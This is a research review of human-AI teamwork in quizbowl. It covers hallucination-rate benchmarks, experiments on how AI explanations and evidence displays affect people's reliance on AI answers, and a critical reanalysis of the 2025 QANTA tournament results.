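The company also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

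wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator leaves out questions the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Lucky guesses are left out because they count as knowledge.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% at high effort, as does its later Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. However, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported a higher rate for Carbon than for Argon when Carbon launched. The amount of reasoning a model does may therefore affect how readily it guesses.

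Developers have changed these rates quickly. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, the same as its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 59%, but this isn't strictly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

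A low rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are reliable. Consider two models that each face 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 11% |
| Model B | 20 | 8 | 72 | 10% | 29% |

Model B guesses much less often when it doesn't know, but its answers are wrong more often because it knows so little. This helps explain why LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%.

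Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 resembles Model A. At maximum effort, it has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable was therefore wrong on about 12% of the questions. That is more than half of the 21% it failed to get right, but only about 13% of the answers it gave. A team choosing an AI teammate by hallucination rate alone would reject the model with the highest net score.

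The rate also can't show how well a quizbowl buzzer would work with these models. The guesser has to propose an answer after every clue, even when the model would normally abstain, and the buzzer needs the model's confidence to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A model that guesses freely could still be a good teammate if its confidence drops when it guesses. AA-Omniscience records whether a model answers but not how confident it is, and it presents each question all at once. It also has no human players, so it can't show whether people are still better than the newest models at judging their own answers. Testing that would require another set of matches like GRACE's, with current models and with players who also state a numerical confidence.

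## What the model shows a player while the question is being read

The 2026 tournament rules allow a player to buzz for the computer. That player has to judge the computer's latest guess while following the next clue, and a display that helps them judge the guess may make them miss the clue.

Even simple displays take time to use. In a study of tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people who saw only the AI's label took six or seven seconds per decision, and they took longer when the AI also highlighted text or gave written reasons. At 150 words a minute, a moderator reads about 15 words in six seconds, which can be a whole clue. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that every kind of help tested slowed people checking facts, and search results slowed them most.

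### Guesses, highlighted words and evidence

In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) tested three displays on people playing quizbowl online with a computer helper. The questions appeared word by word, and the helper updated its displays every four words. The player decided when to buzz and what to answer.

The helper was a text-search system, not a language model. It compared the question so far with Wikipedia pages and old quizbowl questions, and guessed the answer attached to the closest match. It couldn't write an explanation, but it could show the text it had matched. One display listed its ten best guesses with scores. On a question about a river whose central basin is called "the cuvette", the Congo scored 0.1987 and the Zambezi 0.1121. These scores aren't probabilities, but a large gap between the top two usually meant a confident guess. The evidence display showed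 passages from the closest matches. Highlighting marked words in the question that also appeared in those passages. If the player could see the passages, it marked the words there too.

Each display could be on or off, which gave eight combinations, including one with no help. The combination changed at random from question to question, so the researchers could compare the same player with and without each display. After removing people who had answered very few of the 160 new questions, they had 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices. The experts came from an online quizbowl forum and played against each other. The novices were crowdworkers who played without opponents.

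Feng and Boyd-Graber used a regression to predict whether a player would answer correctly, accounting for the player, the question, how much of the question had appeared and, for experts, the strength of the competition. Highlighting helped experts most, and evidence helped novices most. Highlights and evidence together helped experts more than the sum of their separate effects. Novices got no such extra benefit from that pair, and guesses and evidence together helped them less than the separate effects would suggest.

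The researchers think experts were able to use more displays than novices because they knew when they could safely look away from the question and could quickly tell whether a passage was relevant. Highlighted words in the passage made its relevance easier to judge. Novices may have had too much to read.

The regression compares answers at the same point in a question, but the displays also affected how early people buzzed. A display could therefore improve accuracy at every point and still cause more errors overall, by leading players to buzz too soon. This seems to have been a danger for the novices, who buzzed much later than the experts without help but at about the same point with it, although they were still less accurate. Experts also got more answers right early on, but they didn't become significantly more aggressive.

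Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that the novices trusted the helper too much and couldn't tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. The novices had no opponents to beat, so buzzing early gained them little under the usual scoring. Some may have wanted to finish paid work sooner, which would also make them quick to accept a guess.

One question shows what makes evidence convincing at a glance. It asked for the essay "Civil Disobedience", whose author refused to pay a poll tax that supported the Mexican-American War. The evidence was a passage about Henry David Thoreau, with "refused", "poll tax" and "Mexican-American War" highlighted. All three experts who saw it answered correctly before the question was half over. Among experts who didn't see it, the earliest correct answer came 72% of the way through.

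The other question described a man whose book first appeared with a preface by Andreas Osiander, titled *Ad Lectorem*. The helper correctly guessed Copernicus. Its evidence was that the *Ad Lectorem* preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him", which supports the guess because the question attributes the preface to Osiander. But three experts rejected the guess and gave other answers. Feng and Boyd-Graber blame the different wording and the confusing "not". A player with a minute to think would probably have seen the connection.

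Matching words can also make a wrong guess look right. In the earlier question about Alice Walker's trip to Eatonville, a passage about Zora Neale Hurston could match several words of the clue but support the wrong writer. The player still has to check what the question asks for.

The experiment can't show how much a player used any display, because the researchers didn't track where people looked. Highlighting also had the best position, inside the question, while the evidence was below it. At a live tournament, where a moderator reads aloud, highlighting would require a transcript on a screen, and looking at the screen might take more attention than it did online.

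### Choosing displays for each player

In a later study, *Learning to Explain Selectively* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2022), software chose what each player saw on each question. Players always saw the computer's best guess, which now came from a neural network based on BERT, an early Google language model. The software could add other likely answers, evidence, and highlights in the question or the evidence. It could also turn on "Autopilot", which coloured the guess red when the computer would have buzzed. These options could be combined in twenty ways.

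For each combination, the software predicted the player's expected wins, the measure that gives more credit for earlier correct answers. It based the prediction on the question, the guesser's confidence and the player's record. It then favoured combinations with high predicted expected wins, as well as ones it had rarely tried, to keep learning about the player.

Twenty experts played 144 questions against each other, and twenty crowdworkers played 60 questions alone. Some players had software that selected which displays to show them, while others saw every display, a random selection of displays or only Autopilot. One group of crowdworkers saw only the computer's guess. Among experts, the group with selective displays had the most expected wins, ahead of both the group that saw every display and the computer playing alone. Crowdworkers with selective displays did only slightly better than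 those who saw every display, and about as well as the computer alone.

Players who saw only Autopilot did worse than the computer in both experiments. They could have matched it by buzzing whenever the guess turned red, so they must sometimes have ignored the signal when they should have followed it. They couldn't tell from a red guess whether the computer was wrong.

Early in the expert games, the software tended to show the list of other likely answers. After about 60 questions, it settled on highlights in the question as the most useful display, followed by evidence and then the list, which matches the 2019 ranking. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that the list was easier to understand at first. A short trial could therefore favour a display that players learn quickly over one that would help them more after practice.

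If the researchers divided the players evenly, each group had only about five experts or four crowdworkers, so one or two strong players could have produced much of the difference. No expert group played without the AI's guess, so the result doesn't establish complementarity. The scoring also ignored wrong buzzes and strongly favoured speed, counting a right answer halfway through a question six times as much as one at the end.

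### Explanations that make people agree

A language model can write a reason for its guess, which a text-search system can't. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested whether such reasons help people check facts. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims from FM2, the set of deliberately tricky true-or-false claims, with no time limit. Some saw an explanation from GPT-3.5 that included its verdict, while others saw ten Wikipedia passages or GPT-3.5's arguments for and against the claim.

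People were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the passages, compared with 59% when they saw only the claim. The explanation was much quicker to use, at about 1 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But the similar averages hide a large difference in what happened when GPT-3.5 was wrong:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
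| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The rows without an explanation split the claims the same way, by whether GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation gave the right verdict. People were less accurate with a wrong explanation than with no help. Those who resisted a wrong explanation often did so because it contradicted itself. One explanation gave a verdict of false on a claim about where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then listed facts that supported the claim.

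Seeing arguments both for and against a claim prevented many of these errors, but made people less accurate when the ordinary explanation was right. If GPT-3.5 is right on a share *q* of claims, the table implies that people's accuracy is 0.87*q* + 0.35(1 − *q*) with the ordinary explanation and 0.73*q* + 0.56(1 − *q*) with both arguments. The ordinary explanation therefore leads to higher accuracy than both arguments when *q* is above 60%, and higher accuracy than the passages only when *q* is above about 70%. These figures assume that people would respond the same way to a more or less accurate model.

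GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people would have been more accurate if they had always accepted them than they were with either the explanation or the passages. Early in a tossup, though, a model's guesses can be far less accurate. A one-sided explanation is most dangerous then, and a player has no time to read both sides.

Longer explanations don't seem to help. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. In one experiment they varied how sure the model sounded and how much it wrote. The shortest responses, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The long responses had medians of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

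People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated a right answer higher than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest responses, where chance is 50%. The models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities, was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

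Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" paired with a low probability. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in these cases. The researchers selected the cases from existing ratings and did not run a new test, but the result suggests that a few accurate words about confidence help a player more than a paragraph of reasons. Such words would help less on questions where the model's confidence is uninformative, as it was when tournament teams and their AI teammates disagreed on bonuses.

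*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. When 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

An experiment with text that appeared word by word is closer to the conditions of a tossup. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned above a certain income. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it appeared alone, but their accuracy didn't improve, and much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.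 Highly persuasive explanations also made people slower to decide, even though timing started only after all the text had appeared.

### Reasons and evidence that people can check

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a case where explanations improved people's scores. Participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose questions so that the model was right on 60% of them. People who saw only its answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanation scored 72.5%. The explanation made people more likely to accept right answers, and it raised the share of the model's errors they corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%.

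Explanations did not have this effect on visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation, in words or as a map of the important parts of the image, left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made people more confident.

A likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check its argument. A player can also check some quizbowl explanations immediately, such as a model's explanation that taking four from the Seven Sisters gives *Three Sisters*. But a player who hasn't read the relevant book would need a source to check an explanation that an economist once tried to license a garment workshop.

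Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who mostly couldn't check the answer themselves. They showed high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people:

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
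|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

By the paper's own figures, the full reasoning improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, although the paper claims that only the arguments for and against did. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points without raising acceptance of wrong ones, and overall accuracy was 60.4% with both. The arguments for and against helped people catch the most errors, but the advantage over seeing only the answer was about seven judgements in a hundred. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers.

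The value of a counter-argument also depended on how much people said they already knew. Among those who thought they might solve the problem with more time, accuracy was 64.0% with both arguments and 47.4% with the answer alone. Among those who said they already knew the solution, it was 61.5% with both arguments and 80.0% with the answer alone. People sorted themselves into these groups, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to interrupt a confident player with counter-arguments.

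People can also check a model against its sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people up to five minutes to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or ask for more research. Everyone could open two evidence passages, and participants rated these the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% opened both passages for every claim, and explanations did not increase over-reliance. The passages may have prevented an increase, but the experiment can't confirm this because every group could open them.

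Five minutes is enough to read two passages, but a quiz player has only seconds, so evidence they have to stop and open is little use. In *PaperTrail* (2026), a study of a tool that links an AI's claims to evidence in research papers, one participant reported relying on the AI more and checking less because time was short.

### What helps within a few seconds

For a tossup, the best-supported display is the computer's guess and a short source passage with the words that match the clue highlighted. It helped experts answer correctly earlier without making them significantly more aggressive. Novices also benefited from seeing evidence, but they became too willing to buzz, so the display partly just makes them accept the computer's guess sooner. The case for adding a brief statement of confidence is reasonable but less direct, because participants in the Steyvers study were not listening for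 the next clue.

When people can't check the reasons, one-sided explanations mainly make them more likely to agree with the model, and longer or more persuasive explanations can take more time without improving decisions. Arguments for and against an answer expose errors better, but they suit a bonus discussion more than a tossup, and even in a bonus, five seconds leaves little time to read them.

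The quizbowl experiments used much weaker AI than a team would have now. A stronger language model could choose a better passage, but it could also argue more convincingly for a wrong answer. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to show players right and wrong suggestions during live tossups and measure how often they accept each. If a display raises both rates equally, it has made players more likely to agree with the AI but no better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

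## How expert teams hand over turns and take AI advice in live tournaments

In the 2025 QANTA tournaments, experienced players chose their AI teammates, decided whether to let them buzz, and saw the AIs' answers on every bonus. Gor and colleagues describe the results in a preprint from May 2026 and in a conference paper from July. Most figures differ slightly between the two versions, and a few differ noticeably.

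### Players, AI teammates and games

Twenty-three players formed nine teams for an in-person tournament on 14 June 2025 and an online one a week later. They averaged 3.2 years of competitive experience, and several had appeared on national game shows. The top three teams in each tournament won $150, $100 and $50.

Outside developers built the AI teammates during a four-week open competition, submitting about 60 systems for tossups and 25 for bonuses. The organisers paired each developer's best tossup system with their best bonus system and used 16 of the resulting agents, eight in each tournament. Some agents prompted one model for an answer, while others used up to four calls to propose, check and rate an answer. They ran on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, nearly all from 2024 or early 2025.

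QANTA's organisers had told developers that the bonus ranking would focus on how much a system improved a partner's answers. According to Gor and colleagues, the organisers ranked bonus systems by accuracy instead. This may have favoured agents with broad knowledge over those that could fill gaps in people's knowledge.

The teams played 24 games of 20 tossups each, using seven themed packets. QANTA lists one of the paper's authors on the team that finished second in the in-person event, and two of the question writers on other prize-winning teams. They would have had an advantage on any questions they had already seen.

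In one bonus part, a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The humans agreed on nitrogen, and the organisers recorded this before showing them the AI answers. The agent RodeRunner answered carbon with 93% confidence because of an arithmetic mistake, while the agent Magicarp answered nitrogen with 87%. The team kept nitrogen, which was correct.

The first answer didn't count towards the score, so players had little reason to work hard on it when they knew help was coming. They might have done better without AI teammates. The organisers also didn't randomly vary the AI's confidence or explanations, so the study can show which features accompanied good decisions but not which ones caused them.

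Gor and colleagues count 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions. The delegation decisions are tossup responses, each recorded with whether the AIs were muted, and the dataset contains only about 150 mutings. The adoption decisions are bonus parts, and 1,440 is the number in 24 games if a team wins each tossup. If the 387 responses include every buzz, the two totals are inconsistent, because even 387 correct buzzes would lead to only 1,161 bonus parts.

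### Drafting teammates

Before each in-person round, every team drafted two agents, and no two teams could have the same agent. Teams made their first picks in order from lowest score to highest, then reversed the order for their second. Online and in the playoffs, the two teams in a game drafted from the pool just before playing.

Players knew the agents only by nickname and weren't told how the agents had performed in the past. They could see which agents buzzed correctly, and when they won a tossup they also saw their own agents' bonus answers. To test whether teams learned which agents were good, Gor and colleagues used the draft picks to rate each agent, then measured the rank correlation between these ratings and the agents' results. A correlation of 1 means the two orderings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

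In person, the correlation was 0.81 with tossup points and 0.74 with bonus points. Online, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.43, which could be due to chance because there were only eight agents. Gor and colleagues note that players talked more about the agents at the in-person event, so some teams may have learned from others' experience as well as their own.

### Deciding when to mute

A team could mute an AI at the start of a game or between questions, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game. The humans still saw its bonus answers, so they could use its knowledge even if they didn't trust its buzzing.

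Humans were wrong on 20.0% of their buzzes and AIs on 29.4%. Gor and colleagues call the humans' lower rate superior calibration, but the error rate also depends on how much each player knows and how early they buzz. Even if every wrong buzz lost 5 points, the average AI buzz would have earned 5.6 points and the average human buzz 7.0, before any bonus. A team that muted every AI would therefore have scored less unless its humans could answer those tossups themselves.

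Recent accuracy best predicted whether a team would mute an AI. Teams also muted up to 30% more on subjects that are hard for AI, such as music and spatial reasoning. Muting rates ranged from 30% to 100% across themes.

To judge these decisions, Gor and colleagues estimated what would have happened if each team had muted its AIs at a different time or not at all. At each of the 20 opportunities in a game, they compared the tossup points with the AI active and with it muted. They also calculated the score of an ideal policy, chosen with advance knowledge of all the questions and every AI buzz.

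Suppose an AI would buzz on six tossups in a game and get only the first and third right. If the team leaves it active, it earns 20 points and loses 20, for a net of zero. Ideally, the team would mute it after the third buzz and keep 15 points. If the team waits for one more mistake before muting it, they keep 10 points, two thirds of the possible gain.

This helps explain how teams could do well despite muting their AIs at the wrong time. Eight of the nine teams earned more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active, and those teams captured 79% of the gain available under the ideal policy. Yet only 9% of mutings came at the ideal time, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The ninth team, a strong one, muted too readily and lost buzzes its AI would have gotten right.

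The main weakness of the estimate is that a buzz hides what would have happened without it. When the AI buzzes early and wrongly, nobody learns whether a human teammate would have answered correctly a few clues later. When it buzzes correctly, it may have taken a tossup that a teammate was about to answer. In both cases, an estimate that leaves out the teammate's possible answer undervalues muting the AI.

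The estimate also leaves out bonuses and the opponents' free attempt after a wrong buzz. In the earlier match example, including both raised the break-even confidence for buzzing from 33% to 45%. An AI that was right on 40% of its buzzes would therefore seem worth keeping active if the team counted only tossup points, even though it would hurt the team in the match.

Some of the timing figures also conflict. Gor and colleagues write that the average muting came 3.4 questions earlier than ideal. But only 18% of mutings came early, by 9.8 questions on average, which alone would make the overall average about 1.8 questions early, and the late mutings reduce that further. The average muting may instead have come 3.4 questions late, which would mean the late mutings were about seven questions late on average.

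The number of mutings is also puzzling. The dataset has about 150, but if each muting lasted until the end of the game, two teams with two AIs each could make at most 96 in 24 games. In their discussion of limitations, Gor and colleagues describe muting as an action before each tossup, which would allow more.

### What teams gained on bonuses

The two versions give similar results for accuracy on bonus parts:

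| Answer | Preprint | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Humans' first answer | 42.8% | 42.6% |
| A randomly picked AI teammate | 59.4% | 59.2% |
| At least one AI teammate right | 77.6% | 77.5% |
| Humans or at least one AI right | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% | 81.4% |

The preprint's figures imply that both AIs were right on about 41% of parts and exactly one was right on about 36%. A team that knew nothing and picked an AI at random would get about half of that 36% wrong. When the humans didn't know the answer and had to decide which AI to trust, they chose correctly 83.3% of the time. This judgement probably contributed more than the humans' own answers, because the humans knew an answer that both AIs missed on only 3.6% of parts.

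On about half the parts, the humans had no first answer or weren't confident in the one they had. They then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. One team liked to say "AI, take the wheel" when it did this, which gave the paper its title.

The teams' final accuracy of 81.7% is slightly above the ceiling of 81.2% because they sometimes found an answer that neither the humans nor the AIs had given at first. Gor and colleagues report that teams did this in 5.5% of cases, but that is inconsistent with the other figures. Teams kept 98.0% of their own right answers and adopted 94.4% of the right AI answers available to them, which would leave them about 3 points below the ceiling. They would have needed new answers on about 3.5% of parts to reach 81.7%. The reported 5.5% is too high if it refers to all parts, and too low if it refers only to parts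 where nobody was right at first, because it would then add just 1 point.

Some of these new answers could also be the result of differences in marking. Human judges marked answers in the tournaments, but Gor and colleagues used a program called PEDANTS to mark the AI answers. If PEDANTS wrongly rejected an AI answer and the judges then accepted the same answer from a team, the team would appear to have found a new answer.

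### Whether teams beat the best AI

Gor and colleagues conclude that people and AI together did better than either alone. This is true when teams are compared with their own AI teammates. Always using the better of a team's two AIs would have scored at most 77.6% overall, because neither AI can be right more often than the two combined. The teams scored about 4 points more.

The best agent in the whole pool may have done as well as the teams, though. The agents' accuracy on the tournament's question set ranged from 30% to 80%, so the best was less than two points behind the teams' 81.7%. That gap could be luck, since an agent with a true accuracy of 80% would score below 78% or above 82% on about a third of sets of 420 parts. No published comparison covers the same questions, because the teams answered only the bonuses they had won and neither version of the paper gives each agent's accuracy.

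The draft spread the agents across teams, whereas someone choosing an AI for work could use the best one for every question. The results show that experts can get more from two AIs of mixed quality than either AI provides, but not that experts would improve on the best AI available. Gor and colleagues have released their data, so researchers could check whether experts improve on the best agent by comparing its answers with the final answers of the teams that drafted it.

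### How often teams trusted the wrong answer

In the preprint, under-reliance is 3.9% and over-reliance is 1.7%. Its appendix defines under-reliance as keeping a wrong answer when at least one AI's output contains the right one, and over-reliance as switching away from a right answer when at least one AI is wrong.

The reported rates don't follow these definitions. The 3.9% is 39 of 998 cases and the 1.7% is 11 of 666, for a total of 1,664 cases, but the study had only 1,440 bonus parts. At 42.8% accuracy, the humans were wrong at first on only about 824 parts, so they can't have had 998 chances to take a right answer from an AI. The denominators seem to include all wrong and all right first answers, respectively, even when the AIs gave the humans nothing useful to adopt or nothing wrong to resist.

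A chart in the conference paper by Gor and colleagues provides better counts, although it prints the percentages a hundred times too large. The number of errors in each group follows from the corrected percentages:

| Who agreed | Humans right at first | Gave up the right answer | Humans wrong, AI had the answer | Kept the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and both AIs | 398 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
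| Humans and one AI | 184 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Only the two AIs | 7 | 0 | 200 | 2 |
| Nobody | 52 | 6 | 284 | 15 |
| Total | 641 | 9 | 514 | 36 |

In the five cases where both AIs shared the humans' wrong answer, the right one must have appeared somewhere in an AI's explanation.

By these counts, under-reliance was 36 of 514, or 7.0%. Over-reliance was 9 of 243, or 3.7%, leaving out the 398 parts where both AIs agreed with the humans' right answer, which its definition excludes. Both errors were uncommon, but about twice as frequent as the headline rates. The chart also doesn't fully match the rest of the paper, since 641 right first answers is more than 42.6% of 1,440.

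According to Maryland Today, the organisers had expected people to rely too much on AI and were surprised by how often skilled players trusted their own knowledge and were right. Carroll says the study found that people believe in themselves less than they should. But in the counts, teams kept a wrong answer more often than they gave up a right one, which suggests the opposite.

The definitions also miss some of the harm AI can do. The answer to one bonus part about Bruegel's painting *The Peasant Wedding* was "bowls". The humans were considering pies, and the AIs confidently suggested pies and loaves of bread. QANTA lists this as a case of AI misleading people, but it doesn't count as over-reliance because the humans hadn't given the right answer first.

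### Agreement as a cue

Agreement between the AIs was the teams' most common reason for changing an answer, and it was a good one. When the AIs agreed with each other but not with the humans, the AIs were right on 200 parts and the humans on 7. Teams kept their wrong answer on only two of the 200, and they kept all seven of their right answers.

This contradicts the claim, made in both versions, that over-reliance rises above 10% when the AIs agree on a wrong answer. In the chart, the rate is that high only for parts where the humans were right and the AIs gave two *different* wrong answers. Teams gave up the right answer on six of those 52 parts.

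The preprint also reports that teams were right every time they switched to an answer both AIs shared. However, this analysis excludes parts where the humans and both AIs were all wrong at the start, so it overstates how reliable agreement between the AIs is.

AIs built on the same model may also share its mistakes. Six of the eight bonus systems listed in the preprint's appendix used OpenAI models at least in part, and two of them used only GPT-4o mini.

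Teams did worst when one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other had the right one. In the preprint, they kept the wrong answer in 20 of 31 such cases (64.5%), including 17 of the 21 in which they were confident and 3 of the 10 in which they were unsure. The conference paper gives this rate as 57.6% and 60.7% in its text and 72% in its chart. By any of these counts, such cases make up about half of all under-reliance errors.

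Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but keeping an answer that one AI shares is usually sensible. According to the chart, when the humans and one AI agreed against the other AI, their shared answer was right on 184 parts and the other AI's answer was right on 25. The teams kept 181 of the right answers and moved away from 7 of the wrong ones. If all 7 switches were to the right answer, the teams got 188 parts right, slightly more than the 184 they would have got by always keeping the shared answer.

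The 64.5% covers only the cases where that rule fails, so we would expect a high rate even from a sensible team. To show bias, researchers would need evidence that teams ignored good reasons to switch.

### Confidence and explanations

One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted why teams changed their answers. The preprint's appendix covers 307 changes in which the team didn't follow a shared AI answer. Its percentages correspond to roughly these numbers:

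| Reason for choosing the answer | Cases | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| The players' own knowledge | 231 | 90.9% |
| An AI's explanation | 30 | 83.3% |
| No clear reason | 22 | 50.0% |
| An AI's reputation | 13 | 69.2% |
| An AI's stated confidence | 11 | 54.5% |

The finding that the AI's confidence was near chance at indicating the right answer when humans and AI disagreed appears to depend on only about 11 decisions. Teams relied on confidence in those cases and were right in 6. They probably did so when they had no better evidence, so these questions may have been unusually hard. A stronger test would check, for every question part that exactly one AI got right, whether that AI was the more confident one.

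Confidence scores may have been hard to compare across agents because developers chose different ways to produce them. On one bonus part, Magicarp agreed with the humans at 95% confidence, while another agent gave a different answer at 80%. After reading both explanations, the humans switched to the second agent's answer because its explanation cited the question, and that answer was correct.

Gor and colleagues tested 57 features of explanations, including length, quotation marks and GPT-4o's ratings of the reasoning, to see how well each one alone predicted whether the answer was right and whether humans chose it. The best predictor of a right answer was GPT-4o's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question, with 76% accuracy. The best predictor of the humans' choice was whether the explanation contained quotation marks, with 70% accuracy, though quotation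 marks were a weak sign that the answer was right.

These results suggest that people may respond more to how evidence looks than to its quality, but the data include only 90 human choices between explanations, compared with 3,720 AI answers for studying correctness. With 57 features, about three would pass the usual significance test by chance alone. GPT-4o may also have been able to answer many of the questions itself, in which case its ratings of the reasoning would partly reflect whether the conclusion matched its own answer.

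Gor and colleagues highlight whether an explanation cited specific clues as evidence, a feature that did fairly well on both tests. It predicted right answers with 74% accuracy but human choices with only 58%, which isn't clearly better than chance for 90 choices. They also report that such explanations increased appropriate switching by 12%. Agents may cite clues more easily when a question is easy or their answer is right, so the citation itself may not have persuaded the teams.

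### Whether teams improved with practice

Teams' error rate fell from 28% to 18% as the tournaments went on. They also became better at choosing between AIs that disagreed. The share of right choices rose from 27.1% to 75.0% in the preprint, and to 87.5% in the conference paper. Gor and colleagues argue that teams must have learned to tell good answers from bad ones, since blind deference would have kept the figure near 50%.

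The starting figure is a reason for caution, because it means teams initially chose less accurately than a coin flip would have. Perhaps the early questions were misleading, or there were too few of them to give a stable rate. The packet themes also changed between rounds, the playoffs eliminated losing teams, and playoff teams could draft from the full pool before each game. Stronger players with better agents would have made fewer errors even if nobody had learned anything.

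The evidence on skill is also mixed. Teams with middling knowledge best balanced the two kinds of error, while one strong team relied too little on AI and one weak team relied too much. Gor and colleagues write that skilled teams were especially likely to keep a wrong answer that an AI had confirmed, but that skilled players were better calibrated overall. Nine teams are too few to settle how expertise affects the use of AI advice.

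### The five design principles

Gor and colleagues draw five design principles from the tournaments, but they didn't test any of them by changing the system and running it again.

They recommend letting users control the AI by topic or difficulty instead of only switching it on or off. The muting results support this, since a team that mutes an AI after a bad music question also loses its help on later questions it might answer correctly. They also recommend showing a running record of the AI's accuracy by topic, such as 8 of 10 science questions correct. This might have helped the many teams that muted too late. But a single game contains few buzzes on any topic, so the record would need to cover earlier games too.

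Another recommendation is to put the confidence of different models on a common scale. This makes sense whenever users have to compare agents from different developers, even if the tournament evidence on confidence is weak. A common scale also needs to be in place before adopting the proposal to reduce under-reliance by highlighting confident AI answers in areas where the user tends to struggle. With the 2025 agents, that display might have highlighted RodeRunner's answer "carbon".

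The remaining principle is that explanations should cite specific clues from the question. Players can check these citations quickly, and in the Magicarp example, one led them to the right answer. But if people are drawn to quotation marks regardless of quality, developers could make wrong answers more persuasive by adding quotations.

### The 2026 tournament

The 2026 tournament could provide the missing comparison with AI alone. QANTA's *Human Teams* invited players to team up with an AI and compete against other human-AI pairs, people without AI, and AI-only systems. If all of them answered the same questions, the organisers could see whether the human-AI pairs beat the best AI.

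QANTA planned to announce the winning computer systems on 7 July, after the June matches. The page for the related workshop on 11 July, ICML's *Efficient Multimodal Question Answering* (2026), lists organisers and talks but no tournament results. By early December 2026, the organisers didn't appear to have published any results for the human teams. Even if they do, the results will be hard to compare with those from 2025, because teams now earn fewer points for a bonus answer if they look at the AI's answer first.

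QANTA's 2026 leaderboard uses GPT-4o mini in place of a human player. The most accurate bonus system answered 89.8% of parts correctly and raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 15.8 percentage points. Another system answered 88.7% correctly but raised it by 17.1 points, so the most accurate system wasn't quite the most helpful. Both systems were more accurate than the 2025 human-AI teams, but those teams answered different questions.

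## How deadlines and penalties change people's use of AI advice

On a tossup, a player has little time to check an AI's guess and loses points for a wrong answer. Tournament results can't separate the effects of these two pressures, but experiments on other tasks have varied them one at a time.

### Less time to think

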